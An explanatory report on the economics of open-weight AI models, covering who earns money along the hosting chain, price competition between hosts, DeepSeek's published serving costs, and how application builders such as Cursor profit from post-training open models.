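# Can a sustainable business be built on open-weight AI models?

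## What open-weight models are and who earns money from them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China publish such models, as do Nvidia, IBM and Google in the United States, and most of them charge nothing for the download. Other companies then run the models on their own machines and sell access to them, or build products on top. Training a model costs a great deal, yet the company that pays for the training gives the result away. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by the software analyst firm RedMonk, quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, telling analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." The survey also found, though, that 51% of the 96 models RedMonk tracks are open in some fashion.

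### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer runs text through it and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. For a leading model, this takes billions or trillions of words and word-pieces, and thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Once training ends, the weights and some accompanying code are all anyone needs to run the model and produce output, a process called inference.

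Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. Sellers set prices per million tokens and usually charge more for what the model writes than for what it reads. In November 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, so a request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output cost three quarters of a cent. Prices vary widely between models. Forkast's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%* put the input price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, at $0.14 per million tokens in July 2026, against $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models are not equally capable, so the gap is not purely a discount.

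Small open-weight models run on a laptop, but most customers have to rent time on someone else's machines to run big ones, which creates room for a hosting business. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, and RedMonk judges it impractical to run on local hardware. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, is the largest open model in the world, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

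### Open-weight, open-source and closed

The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private. Customers can use the model only through the developer or a cloud company under contract with it, and they pay for the model and the computing together. With an open-weight model, customers can get the computing from anyone and pay nothing for the model itself.

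People often call open-weight models "open source", and People's Daily Online says that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which oversees the term's use in software, requires more. Its *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* calls for the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, all the training data the developer can legally share, and a detailed description of the data it can't. Volunteers who tested existing models against the definition passed a handful, including Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute AI2. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Little had changed by 2026, when Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe.

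A company that hosts an open-weight model needs only the weights, so it hardly matters to the host whether the developer also releases the training code and intermediate checkpoints. It matters more to a company that wants to train the next version itself. The Open Source Initiative points out that outsiders cannot repeat the training without the code or checkpoints. A developer that releases only the weights gives away one finished model but keeps most of its know-how. Some licences also restrict commercial use.

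### Where a customer's payment goes

A customer might pay $20 a month for a writing assistant that runs on an open-weight model. The company that sells the assistant is the application builder, and it owns no chips. It would spend $8 that month on tokens for this customer's requests. It buys the tokens from a host, a company such as Fireworks AI or Together AI that runs open-weight models and sells access through an API (the interface software uses to send requests, which the host bills for).

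The builder may buy through a router, which provides a single account for many hosts and sends each request to one of them. The biggest router, OpenRouter, reported in August 2026 that it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day across over 400 models, including closed ones (OpenRouter, 2026). According to its help pages, it adds no markup to the hosts' prices and makes its money from a 5.5% fee when customers buy credits. Cloudflare's *Unified Billing* works the same way with a 5% fee.

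Finally, the host rents chips from their owner, often a large cloud company. Suppose the rent is $6. The figures here are invented, except for the router's 5.5%.

| Firm | Takes in | Pays to the next firm | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application builder | $20.00 | $8.44 | $11.56 |
| Router | $8.44 | $8.00 | $0.44 |
| Host | $8.00 | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| Chip owner | $6.00 | – | $6.00 |
| Developer of the model | $0.00 | – | $0.00 |

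None of the amounts in the last column is profit yet. The chip owner has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of its $6, and the builder has to pay for staff and advertising.

The research firm Rhodium found in September 2026 that cloud platforms hosting Chinese open-weight models usually pay the original developer no licence fee, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). The newsletter leonliao's *China’s Token Exports Are Exploding* lists five ways for a foreign customer to use such a model: through a router, a specialist host, a big cloud company's catalogue, the customer's own machines, or the developer's own API. Only the last earns the developer money by default. Some developers have started to ask hosts for a share of what they earn.

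Real chains can be as long as the one in the invented example. The coding tool Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, and *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* notes that Cursor's million users could not see which model was writing their code. They knew and paid Cursor. Builders can also choose between hosts. *Who makes money from open-source AI models?*, a post by Kilo, which makes a rival coding tool, found nine hosts for Alibaba's Qwen3 on OpenRouter alone.

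Heavy use of open models is therefore weak evidence that their developers are earning much. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. Investors have put a high price on OpenRouter itself, which takes a small fee as an intermediary. The payments company Stripe agreed that month to buy it for more than $7 billion, a few months after a funding round valued it at a reported $1.3 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026). The purchase price reflects Stripe's expectations, however, and OpenRouter also earns its fee on closed models.

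One company can also fill several places in the chain. Moonshot trains Kimi, sells access to it and offers subscriptions to its own assistant, so on those sales it also earns the money that would otherwise go to a host or builder. But three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights within the week. Krywko (2026) suggests in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the release made practical sense because other companies' machines could make the model available to more people than Moonshot's own could. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, reports that Chinese developers more generally hope a larger market share will later bring in revenue from cloud and support services.

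### Paying for training and paying for every answer

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service. The host in the example takes in $8 and pays $6 for chips, so its gross margin is $2 divided by $8, or 25%. The builder's gross margin is about 58%. Gross margin excludes research, salaries and marketing, so a firm can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

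Ordinary software companies typically have gross margins of 60–80%, because writing a word processor is expensive but delivering the thousandth copy costs almost nothing. An AI model is also expensive to build, but every answer it produces uses chips and electricity, so if customers double their use, the host needs roughly twice the computing. A host loses money on a subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses $25 of tokens, whereas a heavy user of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing extra. Hosts can lower the cost per token through better engineering, which Nagle and Yue describe as much of what hosts do, but they cannot bring it to zero.

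Developers also have to keep paying to train new models. The best public illustration comes from OpenAI, a closed developer. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that in the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, the company earned about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference. That left $2 billion, a gross margin of around 30%, and staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of it. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. GPT-5 had little time to earn that back, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months and OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.2 in December.

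These are estimates from press reports, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clean way to assign research to particular models. Some of the $5 billion surely helped later models too. Still, they seem right to compare a leading model to equipment that wears out within months, before which its owner has to earn the money back. More recent accounts from Anthropic, another closed developer, look somewhat better. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, and that spending covers more than serving customers. The company still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of the year.

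OpenAI and Anthropic set the price for their models and choose who may sell them. A developer of open-weight models competes with them but usually lacks that control over its own models.

### Commodities and complements

Two more terms from economics come up throughout the debate.

A commodity is a good that buyers treat as the same no matter who sells it, so sellers compete on price. Suppose two hosts offer the same model, and serving a million tokens costs each $0.80. One charges $1.00 and the other $0.90. If buyers see no difference, they all choose the cheaper host, and the other must match that price or lose its customers. Matching it cuts the host's gross margin from 20% to about 11%. The first big dispute about open-weight models is whether this competition continues until no profit is left.

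A complement is a good that people want more of when another good becomes cheaper. Suppose a task requires $5 of chip time and $3 of model use, and a company runs 1,000 such tasks at that price. If the model becomes free, the company might run 2,000 tasks at $5 each. Model sales would fall from $3,000 to nothing, while chip time sales would rise from $5,000 to $10,000. A chip seller could then sensibly fund a free model if doing so cost less than the profit on the extra $5,000 in sales.

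### What "sustainable" means

In this report, a business is sustainable if its revenue covers the cost of serving customers, its overheads, and the replacement of its model as the model ages, without continual new investment or subsidy. For example, a developer with $10 billion of annual revenue, $5 billion of serving costs and $2 billion of overheads has $3 billion a year left for new models. It can carry on indefinitely if staying competitive costs $3 billion a year, but if that costs $5 billion, the developer needs $2 billion of outside money every year.

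A loss in any one year does not show that a business is unsustainable. Uber ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023, as Sevilla and colleagues point out. The forum discussion *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* calculates how growth can make a sound business look bad. A company with a 50% gross margin can serve customers with half of its computing, and the revenue will also pay for the other half, which it uses for research and for training the next model. That works as long as the total stays level. If the company expects to need three times as much computing next year, and wants to do as much research now as it will do serving then, research alone would take one and a half times all the computing it has today. Investors have to pay for what revenue does not cover. The arithmetic is right, but it helps only a company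 that already has the 50% margin and whose rivals also stop growing at some point.

Forkast's cheap tokens are a bargain for the buyer, but their low price doesn't show whether the seller covers its costs. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that AI companies will eventually have to stop subsidising their customers, as Amazon did.

The source of the money therefore matters as much as the amount. RedMonk finds that open-weight developers draw on sales of hardware, consulting or cloud services, advertising profits at companies like Google and Meta, venture capital, and state support such as China's $8 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund. Venture capital and state money fail the test if developers keep needing more of them. Chip and cloud sales can pass, but only to the extent that the free model generates them. Advertising profits are harder to classify, because a rich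 parent company can spend a very long time funding a model that never covers its costs.

The costs a firm must cover to meet the test also depend on what it does. An application builder must pay for tokens, staff and finding customers, but may need little more than some testing and a change of settings to replace an old model. A host also gets new models free, though it has to keep paying for newer chips. Only the developer has to pay for the next round of training. Hosts and builders could stay profitable for years while every developer lost money, provided someone kept publishing new weights. If the releases stopped, their models would fall further behind closed ones each month.

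## The case that free weights push prices down to serving cost

One view of open-weight models is that competition between hosts pushes the price down to what it costs to run the model, so nobody makes a lasting profit from selling access alone. People who hold this view can still expect profits elsewhere. Dubach (2026), in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, compares models to the cheapest grade of steel and is pessimistic about the price of tokens, but he expects chip makers, cloud companies and application builders to do well.

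The argument rests on four premises:

1. Several firms can run identical weights.
2. New firms can enter freely, and every firm can add chips when it gains customers.
3. Buyers can compare prices and switch at almost no cost.
4. No firm can serve the model more cheaply than its rivals for long.

If all four hold, the price of an open-weight model's tokens equals its serving cost.

Every host that downloads a model gets the same weights, and customers can become hosts themselves. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights at roughly $15,000 a month for a server with eight Nvidia chips. A builder whose bill from a host is far above that can run the model itself. Switching also looks technically easy, though customers may not switch in practice. Most sellers accept requests in the format that OpenAI uses,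 so according to Dubach a customer can change models by editing two lines of code.

### How undercutting works

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked out what happens when firms sell identical goods and compete on price. Suppose again that two hosts each have a serving cost of $0.80 per million tokens, and that customers want 100 billion tokens a day. If both hosts charge $1.00, each sells 50 billion tokens and makes $10,000 a day above its serving cost. If one cuts its price to $0.99, it wins every customer and makes $19,000 a day. The other host now sells nothing, so it cuts its price to $0.98.

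The same incentive to undercut exists at $0.95 and at $0.85. It ends only at $0.80, the cost of serving, where a host that charges less loses money on every token and a host that charges more loses all its customers. Neither host can gain by changing its price alone, so $0.80 is an equilibrium, and no higher price is. Two hosts are enough to produce this result, and adding more doesn't change the price.

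### What goes into serving cost

The serving cost of a token is roughly the chips' hourly rent divided by the tokens they produce in an hour. A chip that rents for $2 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time costs $0.20 per million tokens. A host has little influence over the rent, but it can get more tokens out of each hour.

The biggest saving comes from batching, or handling many customers' requests at once. For each new token, a chip must read the model's weights from its memory and do the arithmetic. Reading the weights takes as long for one request as for a hundred. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a simple formula for a small set-up, in which the chip time per token is the time to read the weights divided by the number of requests in the batch, or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer.

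An Nvidia H100, a chip that many hosts use, can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so reading the 70 billion weights of Llama 3, stored at one byte each, takes about 21 thousandths of a second. At $2 an hour, a customer alone on the chip would cost the host nearly $12 per million tokens. With 100 customers in the batch, the cost falls to about $0.12. At around 300, the cost is roughly $0.04 and the chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit, so adding more customers only makes everyone wait longer. Real hosts have higher costs because they also have to keep each customer's text in memory and pass data between chips. Erdil's full model, which allows for this, gives $0.27 per million tokens for the same Llama at 107 tokens a second.

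Many large open-weight models are harder to batch because they have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for a token. That saves arithmetic, but different requests need different parts, so a big batch reads almost the whole model. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that a host needs significantly more users to get the same economies of scale. DeepSeek's design sends each token to 8 of 256 experts per layer, so a batch has to be 32 times as large for each expert to handle, on average, as many requests as it would if every token went to every expert.

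Caching lowers the cost of processing input. When a request repeats earlier text, such as a long set of instructions or the conversation so far, the host can reuse stored results and skip most of the work. The last factor is utilisation. The host pays rent on its chips whether or not anyone is using them, so a host whose chips are half full on average pays about twice as much per token as one whose chips are full.

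### DeepSeek's figures for one day

Hosts rarely publish what serving costs them, but in March 2025 DeepSeek did so for one day's use of its V3 and R1 models, whose weights were already public. The two models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day cost $87,072.

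DeepSeek also calculated that its revenue would have been $562,027 if it had billed every token at R1's prices. It called this a profit margin of 545%, which is profit divided by cost. The gross margin, which is profit divided by revenue, would be 84.5%.

Averaged over all 776 billion tokens, the cost is about $0.11 per million and the theoretical revenue about $0.72, so a rival with the same costs could have cut the price by more than five-sixths before losing money. At the speeds DeepSeek reported, a server that rents for $16 an hour could process 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens a second, which works out to $0.06 per million for input and $0.30 for output. R1's output price was $2.19 per million, over seven times the cost.

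The cost figure depends on two favourable assumptions. First, DeepSeek counted only the servers that were answering customers, and at night it moved the idle ones to research and training. A host with no research of its own would have had to rent enough for the daytime peak of 278 servers and leave some of them idle. Second, the figure assumes rents from that time, which have since risen. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for actual deals in October 2026 and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The H100 is not quite the chip DeepSeek used, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how sensitive the cost figure is to rents.

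| Assumption | Cost of the day | Cost per million tokens | Gross margin at R1's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | $87,072 | $0.11 | 84.5% |
| Peak number of servers, all day | $106,752 | $0.14 | 81.0% |
| Rent of $2.74 an hour | $119,289 | $0.15 | 78.8% |
| Both changes | $146,250 | $0.19 | 74.0% |

So the serving cost could have been well above DeepSeek's figure and still have left plenty of room for undercutting.

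The revenue figure is much weaker. DeepSeek itself noted that V3 was cheaper than R1, that people used the website and app for free, and that it gave discounts at night. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* adds that the calculation seems to leave out research and training, and that DeepSeek would probably have had far fewer requests if it had charged R1's prices for all of them. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* takes the disclosure as a sign that language models are turning into commodities. That seems premature, because a seller in a true commodity market could not charge over six times its serving cost, and the figures only show how much further the price could fall.

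### When chips run short

Bertrand assumed that each firm could serve the whole market. The Irish economist Francis Edgeworth pointed out in 1897 that the result changes if it can't. Suppose each of the two hosts has chips for only 60 billion tokens a day, while customers still want 100 billion and will pay up to $1.00 per million. If one host charges its serving cost of $0.80, it fills up, and customers have to buy the remaining 40 billion tokens from the other. That host can charge them $1.00 and make a profit of $8,000 a day, whereas it would make none by selling at cost.

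Prices don't settle at $1.00 either, because each host would still like to undercut the other and fill its chips. But neither will go below about $0.93, because even a full host would then make less than the $8,000 it could get by returning to $1.00 and serving the demand the other can't meet. The price therefore keeps moving between roughly $0.93 and $1.00, well above cost. If the two hosts together had chips for only 90 billion tokens, both could charge $1.00.

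In 2026, hosts could not add chips freely. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a surge in demand for AI chips that spring, with H100 rental prices up 40%, and listed the popularity of open models such as Kimi K2.5 among the causes. Nebius, which rents out chips, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chip models by 17–21% from October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

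A chip shortage doesn't necessarily help hosts, though. If a host rents chips by the hour, their owner can raise the rent until the host's extra margin from higher prices is gone. A host that owns its chips keeps that margin, and one that signed a multi-year lease before the shortage keeps it until the lease ends.

### When one host is cheaper

A host can also keep a margin if it serves the model for less than anyone else. Say its cost is $0.60 per million tokens and the next-cheapest host's is $0.80. It can charge $0.79, take the whole market, and keep $0.19, a gross margin of 24%. It has no reason to charge less, since no rival can match $0.79 without a loss. Its profit depends on the gap between the two costs. If the rival's cost falls to $0.65, the host has to charge $0.64 to stay below it, and its margin per million tokens falls to $0.04.

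The main question is how long such a gap lasts, and DeepSeek's engineering lead was short, partly because it had published much of its own serving code. Its serving system was ahead of what outsiders had in early 2025, but about two months after the disclosure, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported that free software running on 96 H100s had nearly matched its throughput. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens. This does not prove that LMSYS was cheaper than DeepSeek, because LMSYS tested with 2,000-token inputs, while DeepSeek's customers averaged almost 5,000 tokens in context.

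Scale is harder to copy than software. A host with few customers can't fill the large batches that a mixture-of-experts model needs, however good its software. DeepSeek's layout uses 4 servers to process the input and 18 to generate the output, so even the smallest version takes 176 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $8,400 a day. Plenty of companies can afford this, but finding enough customers to keep the chips busy is harder. Dozens of hosts could therefore have a copy of the weights while only a handful can serve them near the lowest cost. By Bertrand's logic, a handful is enough to push prices down to serving cost, provided they have similar costs and spare chips.

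### When identical weights don't make identical products

Hosts can sell the same model at different speeds. DeepSeek produced 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, which allowed it to run big batches. Erdil estimates that serving DeepSeek-V3 at 116 tokens a second would cost $1.10 per million tokens, several times as much as at the slower speed. Some buyers think the extra speed is worth the price. To fit his model to the prices he saw, Erdil had to assume, as a rough estimate, that a token's value rises with about the cube of its speed, so a customer would pay eight times as much for a token that arrives twice as fast. But speed alone doesn't protect a host from competition, because rivals can also run smaller batches and undercut it until the price of fast tokens falls to the cost of serving them.

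Hosts also save money by rounding the weights to fewer digits. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI355X* tested R1 on an AMD chip. The best set-up at 30 tokens a second per user stored numbers in 8 bits and cost $0.37 per million tokens. A 4-bit set-up reached 75 tokens a second for $0.10. But coarser rounding can change a model's answers, so the cheapest host may be selling a slightly worse product under the same name. Hosts that serve the full model might charge more if buyers can tell the difference, but otherwise they have to match a price that doesn't cover their costs.

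Prices can even fall below serving cost, which only limits sellers that need each sale to pay for itself. Advisor Perspectives notes that competition in China was pushing companies to offer AI for free, and that Baidu had just stopped charging for its chatbot, Ernie. A host that depends on token sales can't compete for long with a company that has another reason to give tokens away.

### The limit on what a closed model can charge

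Nobody else can sell a closed model without its developer's permission, so undercutting between hosts doesn't reach it directly. Free weights still limit its price. Call the most a buyer would pay for the closed model's work on some task V, and the most it would pay for the open model's work v. The prices are P for the closed model and p for the open one. The buyer chooses the closed model only if it is left with at least as much after paying:

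V − P ≥ v − p

If competition has pushed the open model's price down to its serving cost, c, then p = c, and the condition becomes:

P ≤ c + (V − v)

The closed developer can charge at most the open model's serving cost plus whatever its own model's extra quality is worth to the buyer. For example, if a law firm values a contract review by the closed model at $13 and one by the open model at $10, and the open model costs $0.50 to run, the closed developer can charge up to $3.50. If a new open model costs the same to run but its review is worth $12, the limit drops to $1.50, even though the closed model is as good as before and the law firm may never have tried the open one.

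He and colleagues make the same point about bargaining, that a credible alternative holds down the price even if no customer moves to it. They cite industry reports that DeepSeek has set the reference price in China since early 2025, including for customers who never used it. They add that this limit loosens when a customer's stored conversations and cached text sit with one provider. The customer would lose them by leaving, so the provider can add the cost of that loss to its price.

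Extra quality may be worth nothing to a buyer sorting emails but thousands of dollars to one looking for a bug that has stopped a factory, so closed developers have reason to sell several versions at very different prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for model use, found 200-fold price differences within a single seller's range, about ten times what differences in cost could explain. Open-weight models should hurt such a seller most at the bottom of its range, where open models are already good enough.

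The argument is less damaging to closed developers than to hosts, because closed developers can keep a premium as long as they stay ahead on tasks that buyers care about. But staying ahead requires constant training, and they lose the premium on each task as open models catch up. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that the pressure falls mainly on the model and less on the services sold around it. If a company earns most of its profit from the model, its margin could shrink before it has built another source of profit.

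### The "no moat" memo

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, made an early version of this case in an internal memo that circulated in April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). A month later, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is an advantage that stops rivals from competing away a company's profits.

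Sernau wrote just after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked. Within weeks, outsiders had made it run on a laptop and trained it to hold conversations. They used a technique called LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged, at a cost of about $100 and in less than a day. A group from several universities made a chatbot called Vicuna for $300. Researchers at Berkeley made another, Koala, for $100, and people who compared its answers with ChatGPT's preferred Koala's or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model once free ones were about as good. In the inequality above, he expected V − v to shrink to almost nothing.

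At the time, Patel and Ahmad wrote that they and the other researchers they asked disagreed with the memo. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also rejected its conclusions in an interview reproduced by Techyes, though he had not read it in detail.

With three years' hindsight, Sernau was right that free models would stay close behind closed ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes the gap as still narrow in October 2026. He was wrong to think that small, cheaply adapted models would overtake big ones, since the leading open-weight models now have trillions of weights. People also kept paying for closed models, with billions of dollars a year going to OpenAI alone. The memo's biggest omission is the cost of the original training, since the $100 and $300 bought changes to LLaMA, which Meta had already paid to train.

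### Nothing left for training

At a price equal to serving cost, revenue covers only the chips. On the day DeepSeek described, a price of $0.11 per million tokens would have brought in about $87,000, the same as the cost of the chips. At R1's full prices, with every user paying, the surplus that day would have been about $475,000, or $173 million over a year. If a rival had forced the price down to twice the serving cost, only $32 million a year would have remained for research, staff and the next model.

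The developer can't recover its training costs by adding them to the price. If it adds $0.10 per million tokens, any host that has downloaded the weights can charge $0.09 less and still make a cent, because the host has no training costs to recover. Holding out for a higher price once the model is finished doesn't help either, because the training money is already spent and a sale slightly above serving cost is better than no sale.

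Hosts have a mild version of the same problem, because they have to pay engineers. Erdil found that hosts' 2024 prices for two Llama models were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. That left less than half of the price for everything else, which may be enough for a host.

Dubach quotes the investor David Cahn, who compares selling computing power to running an airline: fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little, and without a monopoly or a small group of dominant sellers, prices nearly always fall to the cost of that extra sale. Airlines worldwide earned a net margin of 0.8% between 1945 and 2000. An open-weight developer is worse off than an airline in one respect. Every airline has to pay for planes, so fares must eventually cover them, but nothing similar forces hosts' prices to cover training. A developer that expects this has good reason to keep its weights private,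 unless it expects to recover its training costs from something other than selling tokens.

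## The case that profit lies in the product built on the model

Application builders gain from the price war that hurts hosts and developers. Tokens are often a builder's largest direct cost, so the builder keeps more of its revenue when token prices fall. People who take this view think an open-weight model can support a lasting business for the company whose product customers use, rather than for the model's host or developer.

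Some software executives already plan this way. Fitz Nowlan, head of AI at the software company SmartBear, said his team had spent a year and a half exploring what AI could do without worrying much about cost (Kulp, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, 2026). The team now has features it expects to sell for years and is testing whether open-weight models could run them for less. Dhruv Amin, who sells a tool for building apps with agents (models that work through a task on their own), said that most of what agents do isn't hard, and that paying for the best model every time is like "chartering a jet to cross the street" (Gillin, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026). Still, Kulp found in August 2026 that open weights were far from the norm in large companies, so the case rests mostly on calculations and on a few firms that moved early.

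### A $20 subscription

Suppose a coding assistant costs $20 a month and the average subscriber uses $15 worth of tokens from a closed model. The gross margin is $5 out of $20, or 25%, far below that of ordinary software. If the builder switches to an open-weight model whose tokens are 7.8 times cheaper, the token bill falls to $1.92 and the gross margin rises to about 90%.

Actual price gaps vary widely. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) lists July 2026 prices per million output tokens of $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. The table applies those gaps to the $15 bill.

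| Model | Times cheaper | Monthly token bill | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1 | $15.00 | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.3 | $4.50 | 78% |
| The example above | 7.8 | $1.92 | 90% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.4 | $1.32 | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57 | $0.26 | 99% |

Most of the savings come from the first big price cut. Moving from a model that is 7.8 times cheaper to one that is 57 times cheaper saves only another $1.66 a month, so a builder that has already switched once should care more about the next model's quality than its price.

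The table assumes that every model does the job equally well with the same number of tokens. If the open model needs twice as many because it makes more mistakes and has to try again, the bill in the example is $3.85 and the margin is 81%. If the builder keeps the hardest 30% of the work on the closed model, the bill is $5.85 and the margin is 71%, which is still very good.

Switching also adds costs that aren't on the token bill. Gradient Flow's *Your AI bill is a tax on scale* lists monitoring, testing, access control and back-up arrangements among the jobs that move from the closed developer to the buyer. If a builder needs ten more engineers for this work, at $200,000 each a year, it needs about 12,700 subscribers to cover the expense from the $13.08 it saves on each one per month.

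### Who keeps the saving

Rivals can switch too. Suppose one sells a bare-bones assistant that runs on the same closed model and charges $15 a month, only enough to cover its token bill. The builder can charge $20 because customers think its product is worth $5 a month more.

If only the builder switches to the open model, it can still charge $20 per subscriber and keep $18.08. Once the rival also switches and cuts its price to $1.92, the builder can charge no more than $6.92. It then keeps $5 per subscriber, as it did before either switched, and customers save the other $13.08.

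The builder's gross margin has risen from 25% to 72%, but its profit per subscriber hasn't changed. It earns more only if the lower price attracts more subscribers. If their number grows from 1,000 to 2,000, monthly profit rises from $5,000 to $10,000. If customers saw no difference between the two products, the price would fall to $1.92 and the builder would make no profit. So a builder that switches first can earn a 90% margin, but how much of it lasts depends on how much better its product is than others built on the same weights.

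### What a rival with the same weights lacks

The best-documented product of this kind is Cursor, the coding tool whose Composer 2 model started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot welcomed this and called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail what Cursor added.

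Part of the product's advantage is that it fits the way programmers work. According to 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, Cursor's founders set out in 2022 to improve on VS Code, Microsoft's open-source code editor. They built a harness around the model, which is software that shows the model relevant files, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Composer can edit files, run commands, and search the codebase and the web. Cursor trained it in a copy of this harness and penalized habits that annoy users, such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. A rival that downloads Kimi gets a model that hasn't been trained with the rival's tools. The rival could quickly copy Cursor's list of tools, but it would need users and time to learn which habits annoy people.

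Usage records are harder to get. Cursor gives customers new versions of Composer several times a day and uses their reactions to train it. A newcomer can't buy equivalent records, because they show how people respond to this model in this tool. Elon Musk posted that recent versions of Grok, the model made by his company SpaceX, had improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor data, 鲍 reports. SpaceX had by then agreed terms for a possible purchase of Cursor, and Musk had an obvious interest in making the claim. The records also don't protect against a competitor with just as many users.

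Good private tests let a builder see which model is better for its own customers. Cursor takes the tasks in its test, CursorBench, from its engineers' real coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Since the tasks are private, other developers' models can't have been trained on the answers. The scores below are percentages, all from Cursor's own harness.

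| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

Composer gained 25 points over Kimi on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, but only 9 on the public SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot itself reports 73.0 for Kimi on the public test, which would make the gain there less than a point. Public tests may miss what matters to working programmers, as Cursor argues, or Cursor may have made its model good at the kind of task CursorBench tests. Probably both are true, but outsiders can't run CursorBench to find out how much each explains.

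A public test gives no such advantage, because competitors can also use the results to choose a model. DevRev, which sells customer-support software, created an open benchmark for business agents, and its chief executive told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models score almost the same on business tasks.

The most expensive addition was post-training. Cursor first trained Kimi further on a large body of text, mostly code. Then it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The scoring also penalised long answers, so that the model would answer easy requests quickly and spend longer on hard ones. Each attempt needed its own virtual computer, and Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of these per cluster. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as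 many synthetic tasks, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

Cursor has published its method, so a rival could follow it, but would need the chips, the simulated environments and engineers who can keep such a system running. Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work on Composer 2.5 itself. That may be true, but the figure doesn't measure Cursor's share of the value. Without Kimi, Cursor would first have had to train a model with a trillion weights.

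Post-training also loses value when a better base model comes out. The builder then has to redo much of the work or risk falling behind a rival that simply downloads the new model. A builder that relies on post-training therefore has some of a developer's costs.

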